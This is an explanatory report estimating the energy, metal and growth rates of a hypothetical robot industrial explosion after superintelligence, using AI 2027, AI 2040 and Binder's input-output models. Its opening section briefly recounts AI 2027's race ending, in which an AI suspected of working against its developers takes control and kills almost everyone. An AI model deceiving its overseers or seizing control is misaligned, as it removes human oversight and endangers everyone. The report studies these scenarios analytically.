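# Energy and raw materials for the industrial growth depicted after superintelligence

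## What the scenarios depict and how to turn it into quantities

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which a robot economy expands production many times faster than any economy has so far. A robot economy consists of factories, mines, power plants and machines that AI and robots run and use to build more of the same. The idea of an industrial explosion comes from discussions of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in every field. If such a system existed and could direct robots, a lack of labour or engineering skill would not hold industry back for long, but a lack of raw materials or energy still might, because every machine needs metal to build and power to run.

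Several widely read AI scenarios end in an economy of this kind. They describe it through robot counts, growth rates and landscapes, and seldom in gigawatts or tonnes, so anyone who wants to know whether the world could supply the electricity, steel or copper has to work out the amounts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) provides the fullest material for doing so. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to the arrival of superintelligence and then gives two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and humanity loses control and then dies out. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts that AI down and builds a safer one. An industrial boom follows in both endings.

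### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In the race ending, the United States and China spend 2028 setting up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and governments waive the usual red tape. The motive is military, but most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity rather than into weapons or consumer goods. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

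Kokotajlo and colleagues put the doubling time of a fully self-sufficient zone economy at about a year. The one in their story doubles faster because it trades with the human economy. According to a footnote, trade helps a great deal at first, when the robot economy is small and there is plenty of existing equipment to buy or cannibalise, but the benefit fades once the robots need more than humans can deliver. They place this change roughly when the robot economy becomes as large as the human one. From then on, the robot economy must find its own raw materials and energy, and they suppose that its factories will already have built huge numbers of solar panels and mining machines.

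The race ending has few numbers after 2028. The zones are overcrowded by late 2029, and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled all the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and then the AI kills almost everyone. By 2035, "trillions of tons" of planetary material have gone into space to become rings of satellites around the sun.

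The slowdown ending comes closer to explaining how the robots would be built. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that a buyer who took over 10% of the car factories and converted them might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion by February 2028, starts doing this. In the story, output is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of that year, some months before the race ending reaches the same figure. Fusion power becomes commonplace in 2029, and testing that date requires a comparison with actual fusion programmes.

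The recipe assumes one robot per car, which could be too high or too low depending on the robot. A 1.5-tonne car contains as much material as about 21 humanoids of 70 kg. Going from 100,000 to a million robots a month would be a tenfold rise in about five months, but it comes from converting existing plants, so it tells us little about how fast robots could build new plants. The scenario acknowledges that no conversion of assembly lines in history has been this fast. It attributes the speed to superintelligent AIs, which would coordinate with every supplier at once by phone and tell each worker which part to fit where.

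*AI 2027* also uses "robot" broadly. The million a month is a total across general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Footnotes add that many of the machines cannot move and are closer to new machine tools, such as extremely precise metal 3D printers. Many others are drones and missiles. The number of robots therefore doesn't determine their weight or power demand, and neither ending gives figures for these.

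| Subject | Stated in *AI 2027* | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | A million a month by the end of 2028 (race) or projected for mid-2028 (slowdown) | Weight and power draw of each machine |
| Growth | The zone economy doubles in about a year, or faster with trade | Whether robot output grows in step with the zone economy |
| Solar power | Panels across prairies and icecaps in 2030 | Area, capacity and energy delivered |
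| Fusion | Commonplace in 2029 | Number and size of plants |
| Space | Trillions of tons launched by 2035 | Energy for the launches |

*AI 2027* gives power in gigawatts only for computing, not for the robots. Its figures for 2026 include 38 GW of peak power for AI worldwide.

### Stocks, flows and the arithmetic of doubling

Filling in the right-hand column requires distinguishing stocks from flows. A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of robots at work or the tonnes of copper in use. A flow is the amount produced or used over a period, such as a million robots a month. Metal demand follows the flow of new machines, since each machine needs its metal once. Power demand follows the stock, since machines draw power for as long as they work and each year's new machines add to the demand from those already running.

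Electricity has a similar pair of terms. Capacity is the most power a plant can produce, in kilowatts (kW) or, for whole countries, gigawatts (GW, a million kilowatts). Generation is the energy the plant delivers over time, in terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). One gigawatt running continuously for a year (8,760 hours) generates 8.76 TWh. Real plants deliver less than that, and the ratio of their average output to their capacity is called the capacity factor. It varies by kind of plant, so a capacity figure alone is not enough to estimate generation. To supply 12 GW around the clock, solar farms with a capacity factor of 25% would need 48 GW of panels, plus storage for the nights. Plants with a capacity factor of 90% would need 13.3 GW.

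Mineral reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably now, while resources also include known or likely deposits that they cannot yet mine profitably. The boundary shifts with technology and price. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that their robot factories might produce, among other things, new chemical processes that extract useful materials from ore more cheaply. Such a process would turn resources into reserves without any new discoveries, but it would not shorten the time needed to open a mine.

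Growth at a steady rate has a fixed doubling time. At a continuous rate *r* per year the doubling time in years is

T = 0.693 / r

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. When the rate comes as a percentage rise from one year to the next, *r* is the natural logarithm of one plus that rise. The authors of *AI 2027* say that the present world economy doubles every twenty years or so, which corresponds to about 3.5% a year. Doubling in one year is growth of 100% a year.

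They also write that growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude within a few years. That is a factor of about 32, which would cut a twenty-year doubling time to about seven and a half months. If twenty years is the right starting point, trade with the human economy therefore shortens the doubling time from a year to nearer eight months.

Doubling has two consequences for every material. In an economy that doubles yearly, each year's output is about as large as that of all earlier years together, so a supplier that has met all demand up to the start of this year must produce about as much again by the end of it. Extra supply also delays a shortage only briefly. Ten times as much copper in the ground, or ten times as many solar panel factories, delays it until demand has grown tenfold. That takes 3.3 doublings, or three years and four months at one doubling a year.

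### Growth rates in *AI 2040*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that contains more growth figures. The new scenario is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies then build systems at the level of top human experts, stop there for some years, and put those systems to work in the economy.

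Industrial growth stays fast in this scenario despite a deal to slow AI down. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces and summarises a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, gives gross domestic product (GDP) growth of about 85% by 2032–33. Governments then cap growth at one doubling a year by rationing computing power through tradable permits. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, describes double-digit and even triple-digit yearly growth. The signatories confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, because they fear that one side will outgrow the other. In Alexander's example, if America grew at 150% a year and China at 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be nine times as large after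 ten years.

In a footnote to the scenario, world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, and would have risen further if governments had not negotiated severe limits on AI progress and robot production. A reader quoted this footnote beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement. Growth of 85% a year means one doubling every thirteen and a half months. A 200-fold rise in ten years is 7.6 doublings, or one every sixteen months on average.

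The cap in *AI 2040* is thus one doubling a year, the same rate that *AI 2027* gives for a self-sufficient zone economy. *The industrial explosion*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, also estimates that robot factories could replicate themselves about once a year. The three estimates are not independent, because two come from the same group of authors, who wrote in 2025 that they basically agreed with Forethought's treatment of the subject.

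GDP is also an unreliable guide to tonnes of material. In *AI 2040* the government pays every citizen a dividend that, according to Astral Codex Ten, rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, doubling every four months, because the plan ties it to the production of computing power while the prices of most other goods collapse. This does not mean that each citizen gets 64 times as much steel. A 200-fold rise in GDP could likewise require very different amounts of metal, depending on how much of the growth is in heavy goods and how much is in computation and services. The figures from *AI 2040* are useful for the growth rate, but a robot count is a better basis for estimating tonnes.

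Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an earlier and much-discussed series of essays about the path to superintelligence, is harder to use for this purpose. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) links to it among the proposals that nobody has publicly worked through as a scenario in comparable depth. He remarks that such proposals tend to stay abstract so that they fit many futures. Calculating yearly demand requires a dated sequence of output, which *AI 2027* supplies.

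### The reference case

The reference case uses that sequence to test each input. It starts from the race ending's million robots a month, or 12 million a year, at the end of 2028, and doubles yearly output every year after that. The authors give this growth rate for a zone economy without trade, so it is slower than the growth they depict. They state the doubling time for the economy as a whole, so applying it to robots assumes that the economy grows evenly, with robot output doubling along with everything else.

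The calculation assumes that each machine draws 1 kW on average, day and night. It uses two alternative masses, 70 kg for a humanoid (about the mass of an adult human) and 1.5 tonnes for something vehicle-like (about the mass of a car). None of these figures comes from *AI 2027*. The masses are not strict bounds, because *AI 2027* counts a wide range of machines as robots. A small drone weighs far less than 70 kg and a large machine tool far more than 1.5 tonnes.

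The first year's output, meaning twelve months at the pace of late 2028, is twelve million machines. At 1 kW each, they need 12 GW of continuous power, or about 105 TWh a year. They contain 0.84 million tonnes of material if they are humanoids and 18 million tonnes if they resemble vehicles. Repeated doubling gives the figures for later years.

| End of | Machines per year | Power to run one year's output | Energy per year | Material at 70 kg each | Material at 1.5 tonnes each |
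|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12 million | 12 GW | 105 TWh | 0.84 million t | 18 million t |
| 2029 | 24 million | 24 GW | 210 TWh | 1.7 million t | 36 million t |
| 2030 | 48 million | 48 GW | 420 TWh | 3.4 million t | 72 million t |
| 2032 | 192 million | 192 GW | 1,680 TWh | 13 million t | 288 million t |
| 2035 | 1.5 billion | 1,540 GW | 13,500 TWh | 108 million t | 2,300 million t |

The power column covers only the machines built in a single year. If output rises smoothly and no machine wears out, factories build about 2.2 billion machines between the end of 2028 and the end of 2035, which together draw 2,200 GW.

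Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates output in 2025 at roughly 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms, about 670,000 machines in all. The reference case starts at 12 million, 18 times that number. Humanoid output was doubling every six months from a very small base. If it kept doing so, it would reach about two million a year by the end of 2028, a sixth of the reference case's starting point.

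By 2035, the reference case falls well short of what the race ending depicts. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, so a single trillion tonnes needs at least about 17 million TWh, roughly the energy of all the sunlight that strikes the planet in four days. One year's output of machines in the last row of the table uses about 1/1,300 of that energy per year. AI 2027 notes that the material could come from Mercury or the asteroids instead. The minimum energy per kilogram is about a seventh as large for Mercury and close to zero for a small asteroid. Unless most of the mass came from very small bodies, the 2035 it depicts would require more energy than one doubling a year from 2028 would supply.

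The figures leave out a good deal, nearly all of which would raise them. They omit embodied energy, the energy used to make a material or product from raw resource to finished item. They also omit factories, mines and power plants, although most of the new capacity in the race ending goes into these. The computing behind the robots is missing too. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, large AIs in data centres steer the robots over the internet while smaller models on board handle simple jobs, so part of the power for a robot's computing is used in a data centre.

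The dates are also uncertain. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. By July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, a stage that *AI 2027* places well before any robot boom. A later start would shift every row of the table by the same number of years without changing the amounts.

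Errors in the assumptions have much the same effect. Because the fleet doubles every year, an error of a factor of two shifts a date by one year. If the average machine drew 500 watts, the fleet would reach each power level in the table a year later, and if it drew 2 kW, a year earlier. The assumed weight of the machines matters more. Vehicle-like machines need 21 times as much material as humanoids, a difference of 4.4 doublings, so a humanoid economy would reach any given tonnage more than four years after a vehicle-like one.

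## The case that a robot economy could double about once a year

The reference case doubles output every year because AI 2027 gives that rate for a self-sufficient zone economy. People who defend a doubling time near one year start from what existing industry can do. Factories today can produce goods worth as much as their own buildings and equipment within a few years at most, but few of those goods become new factories because there would be no one to work in them. Once robots and AI supply the labour, most of what industry makes could go into expanding industry. On this view, growth needs no new science beyond the automation itself.

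### A factory's weight and a robot's price

AI 2027 offers the simplest evidence, which is that a modern car plant produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. A footnote works this out for Tesla's Shanghai plant, which makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The footnote estimates the plant's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the Shanghai plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, and the plant would produce that weight in cars in under five months. A tower needs heavier supports than a low factory, so the real plant is probably lighter.

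A car plant can't build a second car plant from its own output, because it makes cars and a new plant needs presses and robot arms. It also buys steel, aluminium and electricity from firms whose mills, mines and power stations would have to double too. The whole supply chain therefore takes longer to double than the car plant alone.

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, compare manufacturing's output with its capital by value instead of weight. In 2022 American manufacturing added about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment it held, so at face value manufacturing capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Slow construction and the cost of labour would lengthen that time. They expect running factories around the clock to outweigh the labour cost, and they think superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four,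 which brings their estimate to a year or less.

*The industrial explosion* also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about five months. But that price includes only a modest yearly charge for the factory that made the robot. If owners now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, and the robot population has to double in one, that charge rises tenfold. The paper therefore lengthens its estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace paid engineers and managers.

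The range is wider than these results suggest. The main text of *The industrial explosion* puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years". Forethought labels the whole piece a rough research note in which it has less confidence than usual. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. Davidson and Hadshar credit the comparison of value added with capital to Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder, so Binder's own calculations, though far more detailed, are not an independent check on the idea.

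### From one factory to the whole supply chain

Binder trained as a physicist and is a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) deals with the missing mills, mines and power stations by using input-output tables, the national accounts of what each industry buys from every other. One entry might show how much electricity is used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another might show how much aluminium is used to make a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out.

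The method has a good record over short periods. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it in the 1930s, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), a shorter restatement of the argument, cites this success. Projecting five years of ordinary growth is a much easier test of the method than projecting an economy that doubles every year.

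The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and the model uses 398 sectors. For each of them, Binder sets output equal to its uses. Some of it goes into other products, some replaces worn-out capital, some becomes new capital, and households consume the rest. If households consume nothing and every sector grows at the same rate *g*, the balance is

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here *x* is the list of yearly outputs of all the sectors. *A x* is what production uses up, *D x* is what replaces wear, and *B x* is the stock of buildings and equipment that production needs. To grow at rate *g*, the economy has to add *g* times that stock each year. Moving the first two terms to the left gives

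x − A x − D x = g B x

The left side is the surplus of each good after inputs and repairs, and the right side is the new capital that growth requires. For most mixes of output the two sides don't match, because the economy has too much of one good and too little of another. Finding a mix that does match is a generalised eigenvalue problem, with *g* as the eigenvalue. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, only one mix with every output positive solves it. Its *g*, called the Von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest steady growth that the production methods allow.

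### A worked example with two sectors

Suppose an economy has only metalworks and workshops, and both use the same kind of machine. A machine in the metalworks produces 4 tonnes of metal a year. A machine in a workshop builds 2 new machines a year, each containing 3 tonnes of metal. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

If an economy has 1,000 machines, with 600 in the metalworks and 400 in the workshops, the metalworks produce 2,400 tonnes a year. The workshops use all of it to build 800 machines, of which 100 replace worn-out machines and 700 are additional. The stock grows at 0.70 a year, so it doubles in just under twelve months.

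No other division grows the stock as fast. With 900 machines in the metalworks and 100 in the workshops, metal is plentiful, but the workshops build only 200 machines a year. After replacements, the stock grows by 100, or 10%. The 60:40 division is the eigenvector of this small economy, with an eigenvalue of 0.70.

Adding up the capital needed to build each new machine gives the same rate. Building one machine a year requires half a machine in a workshop and three quarters of a machine in the metalworks, or 1.25 in all. One divided by 1.25 is 0.8, and subtracting 0.1 for wear leaves 0.7. Counting only the half machine in the workshop, as the car-factory comparison does, would give a rate of 1.9. Including the metalworks cuts that rate by almost two thirds, and the 398-sector model makes the same correction for every supplier.

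### The growth rates for American industry

According to Binder, American industry could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years if labour were free and plants ran as they did in the survey data. Most plants stand idle for much of the week, so longer hours would raise the rate. The model has three settings above current use. At full capacity, every machine runs during the plant's existing shifts. At emergency utilisation, plants run day and night, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance and tool changes. At the theoretical maximum, they run all 168 hours of the week without stopping. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between emergency utilisation and the maximum.

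The table gives the growth rate per year, and each row includes the deductions in the rows above it.

| | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing instead of free labour | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
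| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything except consumption included, the doubling time is 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and nine months at 168 hours a week.

Replacing workers costs little in the model. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000. Working nearly all the time at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Each industry rents data-centre computing to run the robots' AI and the AI that replaces office workers. Binder bases the amount of computing on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that assumption, one server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, replaces more than a hundred workers.

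Robots and data centres then make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing mix. Construction accounts for 19.5% and machinery for 17.1%, compared with 4.7% and 1.1% of the American economy today. Buildings and machines would therefore limit growth even if labour cost nothing, which is why the rate falls only from 0.85 to 0.79.

The result is more sensitive to these costs than the shorter article suggests. Binder writes there that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in the full model it cuts the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude, so the computing cost could be off by more than a factor of ten in either direction.

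The deduction for mining and fossil fuels also looks too small, since it lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70 but has to cover both poorer ores and a switch to power without fossil fuels. When Binder models full electrification directly, at projected 2030 costs, the rate is 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage and 0.50 with nuclear power, before accounting for construction lags. Binder estimates that an economy that gives up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. The headline rate of 0.59 therefore best fits an economy that keeps burning them.

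### Waiting for buildings

Construction lags slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. The loss is small when an economy grows at 3% a year and large when it doubles in one. In the two-sector example, suppose that every new machine needs half a year of installation. The machines that start work today are those that the workshops finished six months ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate then has to satisfy

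g = 0.8 × e^(−0.5 g) − 0.1

which gives about 0.52 instead of 0.70. The doubling time goes from twelve months to sixteen.

For the figure of 0.59, Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders add materials gradually, the average lag is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a one-year project. Most factories take one to two years. Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could match that or halve it. The six-month assumption is therefore fairly cautious if robots build as fast as he expects, and otherwise close to good current practice.

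Growth would still be fast with much longer delays. The summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder from July 2026, gives roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) The model has no term for regulation, but permits and inspections would appear as longer lags. With an average lag of two years for structures, which means projects of about four years, the growth rate at emergency utilisation is between 0.46 and 0.49 before the deduction for mining, a doubling time of about a year and a half.

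### Leaving something for people

All these rates assume that industry reinvests everything. Economists often describe the choice between consuming now and growing faster with a formula from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

growth with consumption = (g − ρ) / θ

The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption a year from now than consumption today. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, and most estimates lie between 1 and 2. The last row of the table corresponds to ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5. Its growth rates are 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation and 0.57 a year at 168 hours a week, with doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years respectively.

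In the shorter article, Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This corresponds to about half the growth rate before the deductions for mining and lags. After those deductions the rate is 0.59 per year, and at half that rate the economy would double every 28 months.

Over several years these differences become large. The reference case grows from 12 million machines a year at the end of 2028 to 1.5 billion at the end of 2035. From the same start, growth at 0.59 a year would reach about 750 million, and growth at 0.32 about 110 million. At 0.32, the rate for an economy in which people consumed a good part of the output, that year's machines would need about a fourteenth as much metal as in the reference case.

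Competition could keep consumption low. If two countries start equal and can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year with full reinvestment, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. Binder takes this as a reason to expect high investment among rival firms and states. The military build-up in the race ending of AI 2027 fits this expectation.

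### Why the first doubling takes longer

The growth rates so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops, offices and consumer goods for rapid growth and too few machine tools. To see the effect in the two-sector example, suppose 900 of the 1,000 machines start in the metalworks and 100 in the workshops, and none can be moved. The owners do best to put every new machine into the workshops, which grow to five and a half times their original size in about eleven months. Metal output falls by 9% over that time because nobody replaces the metalworks' worn-out machines. The two sectors are then in balance, and both grow at 0.70 a year. Metal output takes two years to double from its starting level and one more year to double again.

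Binder modelled this change for the real economy with a simpler set of 71 sectors. In the model, a planner continually decides how to use existing capital and where to add more to achieve the fastest long-run growth, while consumption stays at its present level. Over a long enough period, the planner's final goal has little effect on the best route, a result economists call the turnpike theorem. Whether the goal is more electricity or more shoes, the best route is to build up the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the desired product near the end.

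Machinery and metals double within months in this model because their present output is tiny compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Since everything else uses energy, the growth of utilities is a fair measure of the size of the whole economy. The table shows how many years after full automation utilities reach each multiple of today's output if new capital works immediately and the planner invests all output above today's consumption.

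| Utilities output | Free labour, current use | Robots and computing, current use | Robots and computing, emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With plausible lags and savings rates, the first doubling at emergency utilisation takes roughly four to five years. If the lag is half a year and half of output is reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes another 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30% reinvested, the first takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% hardly speeds up growth, because the factories that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

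A simpler calculation shows why the start depends so little on how much money investors put in. Suppose that the robot economy begins with nothing, receives a fixed fraction *s* of present output every year, and reinvests all of its own output at rate *g*. If an economy needs *v* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the robot economy matches the existing one after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g v / s)

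years. The fraction *s* appears only inside a logarithm. Investing 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, gives about five years. Investing 0.1% gives about twelve.

*AI 2027* depicts a faster start, in which superintelligent managers convert civilian factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. In the transition model, however, reusing existing capital brings the doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most. Most of the United States' fixed assets, worth about $50 trillion in total, are in sectors such as housing, offices, shops and hospitals, which are of little use for building factories, and much of the rest makes things that people still need.

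The number of robots grows sooner than the number of power plants. The model has about 20 million robots around four years after full automation, and hundreds of millions after eight years at emergency utilisation. The reference case would build its first 20 million by early 2030, about two years after the zones open in the story. The two counts differ in scope, since *AI 2027* includes Chinese output and stationary machine tools, while the model covers only the United States and each of its robots does the work of about four people. Even so, the model supports the reference case's starting point of 12 million a year less than it supports the growth afterwards.

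### What changes when production methods can change

The calculation so far assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods but replaces people with robots. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how much faster the economy could grow if companies chose again from present and past methods. His central estimate is a continuous growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which would double the economy every four to eight months.

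The most secure gain comes from removing what factories have only because people work in them, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With a separate construction time for each sector, this raises the rate at emergency utilisation from 0.68 to 0.88. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds better management, which would bring average plants closer to the best ones, and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Such equipment makes sense in an economy that doubles every year, because a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all its life. Finally, industries could use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of a present-day wage. All four changes together raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

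Older production methods also suggest that fast growth is possible. The growth rate that American production methods could support has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with machinery and so needed more capital for each unit of output. Binder identified 97 sectors whose products are comparable with those in at least some of the older tables, and used the model to find the best method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. If he includes only goods comparable in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removes the things that only human workers need, the growth rate is 1.12. With all comparable goods, better management and cheaper equipment, it is 1.69 to 1.84.

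The figure of 1.12, a doubling time of about seven and a half months, has the best support of these. The evidence for the higher figures is thin. The limits on how far each kind of equipment could become cheaper and flimsier are estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Estimates of how easily labour replaces machinery come from small changes in wages, but the analysis applies them to a fall of more than 90%. The construction times in these results assume the fastest building anyone has demonstrated and no regulatory delay. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of depletion for the new methods.

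Construction lags also remove much of the gain from faster machines. In the two-sector example with half a year of installation, doubling machine speed would raise the growth rate from 0.52 to 0.91, compared with a rise from 0.70 to 1.50 without the lag. Much shorter doubling times would need better technology as well as better choices among old methods. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* discusses better technology, beginning with energy.

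### How much depends on the assumptions

The tables record dollars, although growth depends on tonnes and kilowatt-hours. This has little effect on the growth rate when each sector makes a single good. If the price of metal doubled in the two-sector example, every entry for metal would change, but the workshops would still build 800 machines from 2,400 tonnes and the rate would still be 0.70. Problems arise when one sector contains many different goods. The model has 398 sectors, but the data on how much capital each needs cover only about 70 broader industries, so each sector takes its industry's figure. The model therefore assigns a chip plant the same capital per dollar of output as a factory that assembles circuit boards.

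Coarser tables lower the overall rate by only about a tenth. At emergency utilisation, the model gives 0.71 with 71 sectors and 0.79 with 398. With free labour and current utilisation, a 45-sector table gives 0.54 for the United States, compared with 0.61, and similar rates for most other rich countries. But the model is much better evidence for a rate of growth than for the supply of any particular material. No table of this kind would reveal a shortage of one metal within a larger category, and such a shortage could stop production even if the metal made up very little of the cost.

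The imaginary planner is also a strong assumption. A real economy would build some factories too early and others too late, and households might not accept years of rapid growth without any rise in living standards. If consumption stayed fixed, investment would take up more than 60% of output by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth, which Binder does not expect of a real economy. The assumption better suits the race ending of *AI 2027*, where AI centrally plans the zones. A reader who reposted the podcast interview by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because Binder calculates the fastest growth possible with a given set of methods and does not estimate how close real firms and governments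 would come to it.

The most important assumption is that robots and AI can do every necessary job from the first day. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that the slowest-improving tasks hold back total output however fast the others improve. Binder replies that people displaced from other work could do whatever machines can't. If one task in twenty still needed humans, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. This reply is weaker if those tasks need rare skills or years of training. At one doubling a year, a twentyfold increase takes 4.3 years, about as long as the first doubling of electricity takes in the model.

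## The case that growth would be much slower

Binder's growth rates apply from the day when robots and AI can do every necessary job. He accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but he interprets their forecasts as predictions that this day will not come soon. Much of the case for slow growth is about that date. The rest concerns what could hold back a robot economy afterwards: an input that nothing can replace, governments and neighbours that won't let it build, too few advanced chips, or too few customers. Only the irreplaceable input is directly a matter of energy and metal.

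### From a working prototype to a billion robots

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He doubts that today's humanoid robots are close to matching human hands or human durability. After someone builds a prototype with all the relevant abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

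Lee's evidence comes from simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still missing from many places. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human upkeep and thin margins. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but the company still needs years to build vehicles and win approval in new places.

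Lee's range does not imply slow doubling. Cotra estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots are now made each year. If output started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, and no robots wore out, the world would have 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 16. The ends of Lee's range correspond to doubling times of roughly seven and twenty months. He therefore disagrees with the reference case mostly about when growth starts, because he thinks the prototype does not exist yet.

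Repair affects the growth rate. A humanoid that goes back to the factory every week with a failed elbow motor is not worth having, and Lee finds progress in reliability much harder to predict than falling production costs. Binder's model suggests that an economy could still grow quickly with fairly poor robots. A robot that lasted a tenth as long would slow growth no more than one that cost ten times as much, and even with tenfold costs for both robots and computing, the doubling time was only a year and a half.

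The last few per cent of each job is a harder problem. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work while a person carries parts to them or fixes them when they break. Such tasks are scattered over the world, in crawl spaces, up telephone poles and at particular mines in Chile, so he thinks even a highly automated civilisation might need tens of millions of people. Many of them would also know things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants.

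Cotra replies that robots lack good brains more than good bodies. Companies have a strong incentive to train AI on whatever a skilled chip worker knows, and a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This is a good answer for tasks where mistakes do little damage, but a weaker one for tasks where each trial ruins a batch of chips. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind, especially if they became cheap and easy to repair. Epoch AI's estimate that humanoid output was doubling every six months is consistent with such a rise, but a count of robots built doesn't show how long each one works between repairs.

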